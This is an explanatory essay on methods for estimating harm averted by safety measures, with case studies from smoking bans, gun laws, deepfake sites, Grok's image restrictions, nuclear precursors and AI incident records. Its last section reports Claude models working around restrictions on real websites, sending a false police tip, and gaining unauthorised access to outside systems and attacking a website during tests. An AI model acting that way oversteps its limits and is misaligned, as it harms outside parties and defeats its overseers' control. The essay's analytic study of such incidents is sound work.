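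Synthetic difference-in-differences, the method of Arkhangelsky and colleagues, assumes that the treated place would have moved in parallel with the donors' average, keeping the old difference between them. Y(0) is therefore 39 + 4 = 43, and the law averted 10. The method also gives more weight to the earlier years that best predict the later ones among the donors. The three answers of 6, 8 and 10 come from different assumptions about how much of the old difference would have lasted. The choice affects real estimates too, since this method puts the average effect of Proposition 99 at 13.4 packs instead of 19.8.

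Other refinements deal with noisy data or reliance on a few donors. *Robust Synthetic Control* (2017) removes noise from the donors' records before finding the weights. *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy* (2026) spreads the weight across donors that resemble one another, and on the Proposition 99 data it kept at least 95% of the original gap. No refinement can correct for a donor that the law affected, or separate the law's effect from the effect of something else that happened in the same place at the same time.

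### Sweden without a lockdown

The use of synthetic control to evaluate Sweden's pandemic policy is contested. Most European countries ordered lockdowns in spring 2020, but Sweden did not. An analyst can build a synthetic Sweden from countries that locked down and estimate how many infections a lockdown would have prevented. This reverses the usual roles, because Sweden's record supplies Y(0) and the donors supply Y(1). *Synthetic Control, Synthetic Interventions, and COVID-19 spread* (2020) is an early application of the method to lockdowns.

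The conditions for synthetic control were very poor. The epidemic was only a few weeks old when governments acted, so there was little earlier data to match on, and a close match could easily be luck. Cases were also growing exponentially. If they doubled every four days, a donor whose outbreak began four days after Sweden's would have half as many cases as Sweden on any given date, even if lockdowns did nothing. Analysts can align countries by the stage of the outbreak instead of the date, but the result may then depend on how they define a stage.

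Even with a perfect match, researchers could disagree about what the gap means. Many Swedes stayed at home without an order, as American shoppers did, so the gap would measure only what an order added. A lockdown may also postpone infections, and a study that ended in summer 2020 would count an infection postponed to the winter as averted.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and MrDeepfakes

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires online platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, closed. Its operators said that a service provider had stopped serving it.

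Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, used synthetic control to study three other sites. They withhold the names of two, a large forum (Website A) and an image-sharing site (Website B), to avoid sending visitors there. The third is 4chan, where they studied a board for requests. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for synthetic sexual images of someone. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, such as classmates or co-workers.

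The treated units were the sections of each site that carried deepfakes, and the donors were that site's sections for other kinds of pornography. This controls for anything that affects a whole site equally, such as a change in its number of visitors. The data cover 48 weeks from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote.

| Weekly series | Average gap after the vote | Rank | p-value |
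|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, new contributors of deepfakes | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, new contributors of "AI-generated" posts | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
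| 4chan, posts on the request board | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The gap for deepfake posts on Website A is about half the section's average weekly posts over the study, and the gap for 4chan is about a third of the board's. The gap for "AI-generated" posts on Website B is only about a tenth. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it.

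The evidence that deepfake activity grew faster than other pornography on the same site is strong for Websites A and B but weaker for 4chan. After Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro removed unsuitable donors, only ten sections remained, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.100. They mark the 4chan result as significant because it reached that minimum, but it does not meet the 5% standard. An outage had also taken 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and posting was still recovering when the House voted.

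On Website B, some of the growth may come from relabelling. Users choose their own tags, and people worried about the law might have switched from "Fakes" or "Celebrities" to "AI-generated". Posts can carry several tags, so subtracting the fall in one category from the rise in another would not measure how much of the growth is relabelling.

The law and the closure of MrDeepfakes came a week apart, so the study can't separate their effects and treats them as a single event. If users of MrDeepfakes moved to Website A, that would explain a rise there even if the law deterred some people from posting. The data also end before the law was fully in force. The president signed it on 19 May 2025, and platforms then had a year to set up a process for removing images.

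Deepfake activity on Website A began to diverge from its synthetic version in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. Users may have anticipated the Act or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which set a deadline of 16 March for sites to assess the risk of illegal content. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis with 16 March as the start date and found a similar gap of 763 posts a week. The ratio of the squared gaps rose from 79 to 635, but this adds little evidence because moving the start date removes the weeks of early divergence from the "before" period, which improves the match and raises the ratio.

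A third explanation for the early rise is that tools for making deepfakes kept improving. Better AI image generators would increase posting in the deepfake sections, with or without a new law, but have little effect on the donors. The placebo test can't detect this because the donors don't share the confounder. The Act may also have affected the donors. It covers real intimate images as well as fake ones, so if it discouraged people from posting real ones in the other sections, the synthetic figures would be too low and the deepfake gaps too large.

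Finally, harm averted depends on the total across all sites, which the study does not estimate. The closure prevented all future posts on MrDeepfakes, and these must be subtracted from the increases elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a count of 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, or about 130 a week over its seven years. If the site was still receiving posts at that rate when it closed, the gaps of 737 and 103 posts on Websites A and B would mean a net increase of about 700 a week. Migration from MrDeepfakes could then explain only a small part of the rise, unless people posted far more after they moved. If MrDeepfakes had grown to 1,000 posts a week, the same gaps would mean a net decrease of 160 a week. To know whether the total rose or fell, researchers would need a weekly count from the site's last months and figures for other sites that its users may have joined.

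## Interrupted time series when there is no comparison group

When a safeguard reaches every user on the same day, or no mix of other countries resembles the one that acted, the analyst can compare the treated unit only with its own past. In an interrupted time series, the analyst fits a trend to the harm recorded before the response and extends it to serve as the counterfactual. Unlike a simple before-and-after count, this does not credit the response with a decline that was already under way.

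### Segmented regression

The usual tool is segmented regression, which fits one line before the response and another after it:

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂X + β₃X(t − t₀) + ε.

Y is the harm in period t, t₀ is the period in which the response begins, and X is 0 before t₀ and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ the earlier trend. β₂ is the sudden change in level at t₀, β₃ is the change in slope, and ε is the remaining variation. In any period after the response begins,

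harm averted = −[β₂ + β₃(t − t₀)].

Suppose a city has 100 incidents in month 0, and the number falls by 1 each month. A safety law takes effect in month 24, when the earlier trend would have led to 76 incidents. The city has 70 instead, and the number then falls by 1.5 a month. The change in level, β₂, is −6 and the change in slope, β₃, is −0.5, so the law averted 6 incidents in its first month, 11.5 in its twelfth and 105 over the year. Comparing the average month of that year with the average month of the previous two years would have given an annual estimate of 321.

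*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) multiplies X in the last term by the time since the start of the study, not the time since the response. β₂ is then the gap between the two lines in month 0, two years before the law. In the example it would be +6, which a careless reader would mistake for an increase in harm.

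Their example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The data are 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events such as heart attacks. The researchers who first studied the ban assumed an immediate drop with no change in slope, because earlier evidence suggested that the acute risk from passive smoking fades quickly. Analysts should also choose the shape of the effect before looking at the outcome. The estimated effect was an 11% fall in admissions. There were 9,802 admissions in 2005, so the ban averted about 1,160 that year. This is more than the raw decline of 576 from 2004 because admissions had been rising before the ban, and the regression extended that rise.

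Many harms also follow the seasons. If a law starts in March and the record ends in September, a winter illness will seem to have declined. To adjust for this, analysts can give each calendar month its own constant in the model, or add sine and cosine waves that repeat every year. Adding waves to the model of the Italian data changed the estimated fall from 10.6% to 11.5%.

Neighbouring months often resemble each other even after this adjustment, a pattern called autocorrelation. If each month's deviation from the trend has a correlation of 0.5 with the next month's, 60 months provide about as much information about an average as 20 independent months would. An analyst who ignores this will report too narrow a confidence interval. To avoid this, the analyst can plot what the regression leaves unexplained and, if a pattern remains, use a method that allows for it, such as Prais regression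 or an ARIMA model, which predicts each value from earlier values and earlier errors.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues set no minimum number of observations, because the number needed depends on the noise and the size of the effect. If monthly counts scatter independently around a straight trend with a standard deviation of 10 incidents, a trend fitted to 12 months of data and projected a year ahead has a standard error of about 15 incidents. The error falls to about 7 with 24 months of data and about 4 with 48. Two years of monthly data before the response and one year after is therefore a sensible minimum. Equal numbers of observations before and after give the most power, but very old data can mislead if the trend has changed since.

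### What else can bend the line

Lopez Bernal and colleagues rank interrupted time series among the strongest methods available without randomisation, but only comparisons with trials can test this claim. The main weakness is that anything else that happens at t₀ looks like an effect of the response. A sign of this problem is a change on the same date in an outcome that the response could not have affected. If cyclists' head injuries fall after a helmet law but their broken legs fall just as much, perhaps fewer people are cycling.

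Changes in how officials record cases cause the same problem. A jump in one category matched by a drop in a related category suggests that officials have relabelled cases. Incident databases built from press reports have a related problem, because a warning makes reporters look harder for incidents.

Some responses have no clear starting date. If people act early, the trend changes before t₀, and if they act gradually, the estimate changes when the analyst moves t₀ by a few months. Leaving the transition period out of the analysis helps with both problems.

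Finally, the old trend might not have lasted. This is obvious when extending the trend gives fewer than zero deaths, but it can be harder to see. Hospitals in Italy had been adopting a new blood test for heart damage since 2000. If the test caused the rise in recorded admissions and most hospitals had it by 2005, the rise would have stopped even without the ban. The ban would then have averted closer to 576 admissions than 1,160.

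### Regression to the mean

People tend to act on a warning after something terrible has happened. Part of any spike is bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat, so harm usually falls afterwards even if nobody responds. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If μ is the long-run average, x is the count in the spike year and ρ is the correlation between one year's count and the next, then for a series without a trend

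expected count next year = μ + ρ(x − μ).

Suppose a town averages 50 incidents a year, has 80 in a bad year and then passes a law. If the correlation between one year's count and the next (ρ) is 0.2, the expected count for the next year is 56 without the law. If 52 incidents occur, the law averted about 4, but a before-and-after comparison would give 28.

Segmented regression does not remove the problem, because a spike just before the response pulls the end of the fitted trend line upwards. If there are 50 incidents in each of nine years and 80 in the tenth, the line rises by 1.6 a year and reaches 62 in year 11 and 69 in year 15. If incidents then return to 50 a year, a law that has no effect will seem to avert 12 incidents in its first year and 19 in its fifth.

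An analyst should be suspicious of the estimate whenever the highest values come right before the response. Repeating the analysis without the event that prompted the response shows how much the estimate depends on that event. Earlier spikes that led to no response show how quickly harm falls by itself.

### Australia's 1996 gun law

In 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's governments responded with the National Firearms Agreement, under which they banned semi-automatic rifles and some shotguns, tightened licensing, and bought back and destroyed more than 600,000 guns. Every state had put the agreement into effect by the end of 1997.

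Gun homicides fell from 99 in 1996 to 75 in 1997, according to the yearly counts in Baker and McPhedran (2007), *Gun laws and sudden death*, but the 1996 figure includes the massacre. If 1996 is excluded, gun homicides did not fall in the first years after the law. They averaged 55 a year from 1993 to 1995 and 64 from 1997 to 1999.

Baker and McPhedran, who both had affiliations with shooting organisations, fitted an ARIMA model to data from 1979–1996 and compared its forecasts with what happened up to 2004. They concluded that the law had no effect on gun homicide and might have reduced gun suicide. Neill and Leigh (2007), in *Weak Tests and Strong Conclusions*, used longer records and modelled the logarithm of the death rate, which keeps predicted deaths above zero, whereas Baker and McPhedran's models, extended to 2010, predicted a negative number of gun homicides.

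| Analysis | Gun suicides averted per year | Gun homicides averted per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and McPhedran, rates from 1979 | 126 | 2 |
| Neill and Leigh, logarithms from 1979 | 142 | 14 |
| Neill and Leigh, rates from 1969 | 158 | 26 |
| Neill and Leigh, logarithms from 1915 | 233 | 35 |
| Neill and Leigh, rates from 1915 | 247 | 36 |

Gun deaths were unusually high around 1979. Neill and Leigh point out that starting the record at a peak makes the decline before the law look steep, which lowers the forecast and understates the law's effect. Their longest record has the opposite weakness, giving a high forecast of 2.47 gun suicides per 100,000 people even though the rate had been falling for nearly a decade and was already down to 2.1 in 1996. If the rate had stayed at 2.1, the law would have averted about 175 gun suicides a year. The homicide forecasts are also suspect, because the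 last year in the data is the year of the massacre.

Chapman, Alpers and Jones (2016), in *Association between gun law reforms and intentional firearm deaths in Australia, 1979-2013*, used deaths by other means to check whether something besides the law might explain the fall in gun deaths. Gun deaths fell by 3% a year before the law and 4.9% a year after it. Suicides and homicides without guns rose by 2.1% a year before the law and fell by 1.4% a year after it, a larger change. Chapman and colleagues therefore said that it was "not possible to determine" whether the law caused the faster fall in gun deaths.

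Neill and Leigh object to using these other deaths both as a comparison group and as a test for substitution, in which people denied a gun turn to another method. If other deaths rise, a critic can blame substitution, and if they fall, the critic can say that all violent death was declining, so the law gets no credit either way. The yearly counts do suggest that most of the rise in suicides without guns had a cause other than substitution. Between 1996 and 1998, these suicides rose by 455 while gun suicides fell by 160.

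A placebo test weakened the case for the law even more. Ukert, Andreyeva and Branas (2017), in *Time series robustness checks*, gave the law false starting dates between 1990 and 1995 and re-ran the kind of analysis Chapman and colleagues had used. They found statistically significant effects in 19 of 36 models, when about two would be expected by chance. Gun deaths were not following a straight line before the law, so almost any date could look like a turning point.

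Lee and Suardi (2008), in *The Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, instead estimated the date of any break from the data, which allows for early or delayed effects. They found no break in 1996 or 1997 and concluded that the law had no large effect. However, one of their tests dated a break in gun suicides to 1987, with a 90% confidence interval from 1978 to 2001. A test that imprecise could easily miss an effect of the law, especially with only eight years of data after the law.

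Studies with comparison groups have not settled the matter. *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (Leigh and Neill) used differences between states to estimate that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80%. A synthetic control study, described in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, compared Australia with a mix of 28 countries and found that homicides fell but suicides did not, roughly the reverse of the time-series results. *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, a review by Ramchand and Saunders, finds the best support for reductions in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women. *The effect of gun buy‐back law reform on homicides and suicides* (Duenow and Connelly, 2023) still describes the effect on gun deaths overall as largely unresolved.

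Australia may soon provide better evidence. After the 2025 attack at Bondi Beach, New South Wales scheduled a new buyback to start on 2 November 2026. It was the only state to have signed up by late October, according to The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026), although the capital territory also planned to join. The other states could serve as a comparison group. If the tighter licence checks in the federal laws of January 2026 apply everywhere, the comparison would measure only what the buyback added. An analyst should again leave out the attack itself.

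### Grok's image restrictions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In December 2025 users were asking it to alter photographs of women, often to put them in bikinis. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date. By its conservative estimate, at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

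X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January. In mid-January it announced that the Grok account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53% of a sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%.

The share fell by more than four fifths, but the number of images matters more to the people in them, and that number had spiked. Interest in a new trick fades, so some of the surge would have ended without any restriction. Suppose that by 14 January Grok was posting 30,000 images a day, of which 10%, or 3,000, showed minimal attire. Suppose also that the share would have stayed at half without the restrictions. The number of these images averted then depends almost entirely on how fast interest would have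 faded.

| Without the restrictions | Minimal-attire images per day by 14 January | Averted per day |
|---|---|---|
| The surge continues at its nine-day average | 245,000 | 242,000 |
| The surge halves every three days from 8 January | 74,000 | 71,000 |
| Use returns to its level before 31 December | 17,000 | 14,000 |

Fading novelty is less likely to explain the fall in the share of images showing minimal attire, because most of the first sample dates from before Musk's posts. A change in who was using Grok is a more likely explanation. Verified users made 22% of the images before the first restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. If 60% of unverified users' images showed minimal attire, the overall share of 53% implies a share of only 28% among verified users. The paywall would then have cut the overall share from 53% to 28% even if Grok had refused no requests.

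The share dropped before 15 January, the date under which AI Forensics lists X's announcement. X may have switched on the filter before announcing it, or users may have been reacting to something else. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation the same day. Two measurements about two weeks apart cannot separate the effects of these events, and they are far too few for a segmented regression.

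The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own website and app, where people could make more explicit images in private. AI Forensics and Wired had reported this on 7 January, before the paywall, so the presence of such images there does not show that the paywall caused anyone to move. If the restrictions averted 71,000 images a day on X and users made 30,000 more a day on the website and app, the net figure would be 41,000. That figure still counts a private image the same as one posted publicly in reply to the victim, although the two do different harm.

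Hourly counts of requests and images from October to March, split between paying and other users, would answer most of these questions. Paying users kept their access after the paywall began, so their requests between then and the start of the filter would show how fast interest was fading. Comparing the share of paying users' images that showed minimal attire before and after would remove the effect of the changing mix of users. An abrupt drop in images when the filter came on, while requests continued, would suggest that the filter caused it, whereas an earlier drop in requests would suggest fading novelty or fear of punishment. Researchers should use one definition of minimal attire throughout, because Grok went on producing images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, which some classifiers might not count.

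Outsiders could do part of this work, since people made their requests in public posts. But estimating displacement requires linking accounts on X to use of the website and app, which only xAI can do. The European Commission has ordered X to keep its internal data on Grok until the end of 2026, so regulators may be able to obtain the figures.

### Dating a change without explaining it

A related but weaker method is to look for bends in a trend and note which events they follow. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) sorted 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT by topic. They then fitted a line to each topic's share of posts, allowing it to bend only at twelve major model releases, and kept a bend if it appeared in at least half of 100 resampled versions of the data. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support and about emotional attachment to it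 began to rise almost immediately after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

Dai and colleagues call this a simplified interrupted time series and do not claim that it establishes cause. The line can bend only at a release, so the method attributes any nearby change to a release. With twelve releases in about three years, even a change on a random date would usually fall within six weeks of one. The posts also reflect what people thought worth writing about, which may differ from how they used the product. The method is better suited to early warning than to establishing cause. Dai and colleagues show that a version running in real time could have detected the rise by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem.

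## Near misses and accident precursors

An analyst can extrapolate a trend in harm only if enough harm has occurred to establish one. Nuclear meltdowns are too rare, and many of the AI catastrophes people fear have never happened. The alternative is to study near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. If the ratio of near misses to harmful events is known and stable, an analyst can use a fall in near misses to estimate the harm averted.

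The best-known rate comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he reported that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody. Safety managers call this pattern the safety triangle. In his 1969 version, Frank Bird counted 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged only property and 600 near misses for every serious injury, according to the website Welly.

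Predicting deaths from the triangle requires two separate assumptions. The ratio must be stable, so that 300 harmless accidents go with one major injury at any site, and small and large accidents must share causes, so that preventing small ones also prevents large ones. A factory could have one explosion for every 1,000 paper cuts for decades, and a campaign against paper cuts would still prevent no explosions.

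### Tests of the triangle

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his original files do not exist. The safety consultant Fred Manuele pointed this out in a 2002 book, and noted that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explanation, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) also disputed the idea that reducing minor accidents reduces serious ones in proportion. He argued that many deaths and severe injuries happen without any warning from smaller incidents.

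*Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, an article from the American Society of Safety Professionals, reports that the rate of recorded non-fatal injuries in American workplaces fell by 51% over 15 years, while the death rate fell by only 25.5%. If the ratio of minor to fatal injuries were stable, both rates would have fallen by the same proportion. Some of the gap may come from companies that stopped recording minor injuries, which are much easier to hide than deaths.

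The most detailed test is Yorio and Moore's *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), which used records of 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They checked whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. The odds ratios in the table show how much each extra incident multiplied the odds of a death the following year.

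| Type of incident | Number recorded | Odds ratio, considered alone | Odds ratio, allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Reportable event with no injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Yorio and Moore found that every type of mine incident, considered alone, predicted deaths. Much of this was because larger mines have more incidents of every kind, including fatal ones. Once the researchers controlled for hours worked and the other types of incident, only disabling injuries and events with no injury still predicted deaths.

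The study gives no stable figure for how many small incidents equal one large one. Odds ratios multiply, so about 25 no-injury events at 1.08 each have the same effect as one disabling injury at 6.63, not the roughly 83 that Yorio and Moore calculated. With the adjusted odds ratios, the number is about 16.

No-injury events were also rarer in these records than injuries, the reverse of Heinrich's triangle. Mines have to report only certain dangerous ones, such as fires, explosions and roof falls. About three quarters of the no-injury events were rock falls that could easily have killed someone, which may be why they predicted deaths better than ordinary injuries did. They may also have predicted deaths partly because they indicate that a mine is underground. Roof falls happen in underground mines, whereas nearly half the mines in the study produced sand and gravel, and the regressions adjusted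 for hours worked but not for the type of mine.

A clearer triangle appeared when Yorio and Moore grouped mines by the number of working days lost to injury. Mines with more than 100 lost or restricted days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that had no such days. But they chose this grouping after seeing the results of several, which makes a pattern easier to find. They concluded that fewer small incidents should mean fewer deaths, but by an unknown proportion. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found that lesser incidents at a mine predicted later deaths, but it used the same agency's records and shares an author with the earlier study, so it does not independently confirm the finding.

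### Which small accidents could have killed someone

The ASSP article describes a study of 1,028 cases from seven multinational companies. The researchers judged whether each incident could realistically kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. A fall from a height would meet this test, but a back strain from lifting a box would not. On average, 21% of reported cases had this potential, and the share ranged from 10% to 36% across companies.

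The causes differed too. In a sample of 55 serious or potentially serious cases, 42% involved a breakdown in life-saving rules, such as those for working at height, compared with none of the 35 cases without serious potential. This comparison is partly circular, because anyone judging whether an accident could have been fatal will look at whether it involved heights or heavy machinery. But it shows that a count of all injuries mixes very different risks. The researchers left out fires and explosions that killed several people, so the study provides little evidence about the causes of catastrophes.

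Suppose a company has 1,000 minor accidents a year, of which 210 could have been fatal. A campaign for better gloves prevents 400 cut fingers, none of which could have killed anyone. The total falls by 40%, but the expected number of deaths does not change. An analyst who relies on the accident triangle would wrongly predict that deaths will fall by 40% too.

A change in reporting can distort the estimate even more. Suppose a site has 600 no-injury accidents a year and workers report a quarter of them, or 150. Multiplying the reports by Heinrich's 1/300 gives an estimate of 0.5 major injuries. The company then runs a safety campaign that cuts accidents to 480 and doubles the share that workers report. There are now 240 reports, so the estimate rises by 60%, to 0.8, even though the site has become safer. A company that punishes workers for reporting would see its estimate fall and could claim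 to have averted injuries.

Some responses change the ratio of near misses to harmful accidents. A safety net under a scaffold turns fatal falls into near misses, so deaths go down while near misses go up. Any safeguard that limits the damage instead of preventing the accident has this effect.

### Giving each event its own probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates the probability that each event at a nuclear plant would have led to core damage (damage to the reactor's fuel from overheating), rather than using a single ratio. Its accident sequence precursor programme grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and a 1978 review that had called for this kind of analysis.

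NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. Plant operators must report certain failures, and a contractor screens out about 85% of the reports as minor. For each remaining event that needs detailed analysis, an analyst uses a computer model of that plant, which contains the sequences of failures that could damage the core and the probability of each failure. The analyst marks the equipment that broke as failed, leaves the rest at its usual probability of failing, and recalculates the risk. The analyst also considers whether staff could have repaired the fault in time. A second analyst checks the work, and if the event counts as a precursor, the plant's operator has 30 days to comment.

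For an event that could have started an accident, such as a loss of outside power, the result is a conditional probability, the chance of core damage given that event. At the Catawba plant in 1996, a transformer fault cut off outside power and a breaker then failed to connect one of the emergency generators. Staff closed the breaker after nearly two and a half hours. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000.

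If equipment was merely broken, the result is the increase in the probability of core damage over the whole time it was out of action, since a broken backup pump may not be needed for months. In both cases, the NRC counts an event as a precursor only if the figure is at least 1 in a million, with a higher cut-off for some events that could have started an accident. The calculation includes harm that could easily have followed, even though people often find a near miss reassuring because nothing bad happened.

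Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of accidents. For three events with probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000,

expected accidents = 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00111.

If the same three events happened at 900 plants, we would expect about one accident. The first event accounts for 90% of the total, so a simple count of three near misses would omit most of the information.

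The 0.00111 is the expected number of accidents with the response in place, so to estimate the harm averted, the analyst has to run the model again without the response. Suppose regulators had required an extra generator after a warning, and that without it the first two events would have been ten times as likely to lead to an accident. The third event didn't involve a loss of power, so its probability stays the same. The total without the generator is 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.00001 = 0.01101, and the rule averted 0.0099 expected accidents. This assumes that the same three events would have happened without the rule. If the rule also made such events rarer, the analyst needs one of the earlier methods to estimate how many more there would have been.

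### What the method needs

The method depends on complete reports of events, including those that harmed nobody. It also needs a model of every important path from an event to the accident, and failure rates for the barriers along each path. Nuclear plants can supply these rates because they regularly test their pumps, valves and generators, which fail often enough for the rates to be estimated.

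The hardest part is deciding whether barriers fail independently. If each of two generators independently fails 1 time in 100, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a mistake in the maintenance manual, both fail about 1 time in 900. An analyst who assumed independence would then underestimate the risk about elevenfold.

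Such an error is hard to correct from experience. Whether the expected number of accidents is 0.001 or 0.01, there will almost certainly be none, so a clean record can't show which figure is right. Analysts can check the failure rates of single parts, but the probability of the whole accident still comes from the model.

### Recent results from nuclear plants

American nuclear plants submitted 165 event reports in 2024. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), 24 of these needed further analysis and nine were precursors. An inspection finding added a tenth. There were 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began.

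Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each contributed about 67 times as much risk as one of the others. Preventing those two would have cut the total risk by nearly two thirds but the number of precursors by less than 3%.

The NRC found no significant trend over the decade in either the number of precursors (p = 0.6) or their total risk (p = 0.7). It took the lack of an increase as a sign that its oversight and the industry's risk management remain effective. In an earlier annual report, the NRC had drawn the same conclusion from a falling trend. Neither result shows what would have happened with less oversight. The test is also weak because there were only 74 events. If precursors occur independently, their number would have to fall by more than a third between the first five years and the last five for the drop to be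 clearly distinguishable from chance.

### AI incidents in the news

AI has no equivalent of the NRC's event reports. The main public records are the AI Incident Database, to which people submit mostly news stories, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. The AI Incident Database listed 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The number of incidents in such a record depends on how often AI causes harm, how many people use it, and how interested journalists are.

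*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the database with a better record, California's collision reports for self-driving cars. Companies that test these cars in the state must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Over 85 months, the database recorded between 0 and 4 self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded between 0 and 22 collisions.

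The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated (0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting never produced a significant match. Abraham and colleagues also used each record to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Part of the mismatch may arise because the database also included incidents outside California and some involving Tesla cars with a human supervisor.

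When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The news-based record shows no such break, so an analyst who used it would have missed the effect of even this drastic measure. Collisions fall when fewer cars are on the road, so the analyst also needs the mileage to find out whether the remaining cars became safer. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents per mile declined between late 2020 and late 2024, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

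### Laws and policies against deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues also looked for the effects of 22 governance events on deepfakes, including state laws, platform rules and international agreements. They took 296 deepfake incidents from the database and adjusted the monthly counts for media attention and for the popularity of deepfake software. They then compared the average of this adjusted risk in the three months before each event with the average in the three months after.

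Abraham and colleagues published details for six of the events. Risk fell significantly, by 1.78 standard deviations, after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020. It rose by almost the same amount after Facebook launched a competition to detect deepfakes in December 2019. It did not change significantly after a Texas law, a California law, the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety or the start of the EU AI Act. They suggest that rules reduce deepfakes when they apply to a platform that can enforce them, but fail when they have to reach anonymous users.

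The data cannot support that conclusion. Around the time of TikTok's update, the database recorded only about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, or about one every three months, so a single news story more or less could greatly change the adjusted risk. TikTok was also only one of many places where people could post deepfakes, and a later wave of labelling by platforms, in March 2024, had no significant effect.

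The tests also have no comparison group, and their periods overlap because the events are so close together. The Californian law came a month after Facebook's competition, so those two tests share most of their data. The three months after the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 are uninformative because the Act's duties had not yet begun. Abraham and colleagues call the comparisons descriptive, since nobody assigned the policies at random.

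### Claude's actions on real websites

AI companies have much better records of what their own models do than journalists have. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions its Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam.

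Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents that summer. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of its most powerful models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup left them connected. One uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Breaking into a real system is already a harm, so these incidents count as near misses only in relation to more serious harm.

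Anthropic would have to define the accident before it could assign probabilities to such events as the NRC does. Core damage means the same thing at every plant, but the false tip and the malicious package could have led to very different harms. For the tip, the accident might be the arrest of an innocent person. If 10% of false tips get past the spam filter, detectives act on 20% of those, and 5% of those investigations end in a wrongful arrest, then the tip had a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05) of leading to one. These numbers are invented, but police departments could estimate the real ones from their records of past tips.

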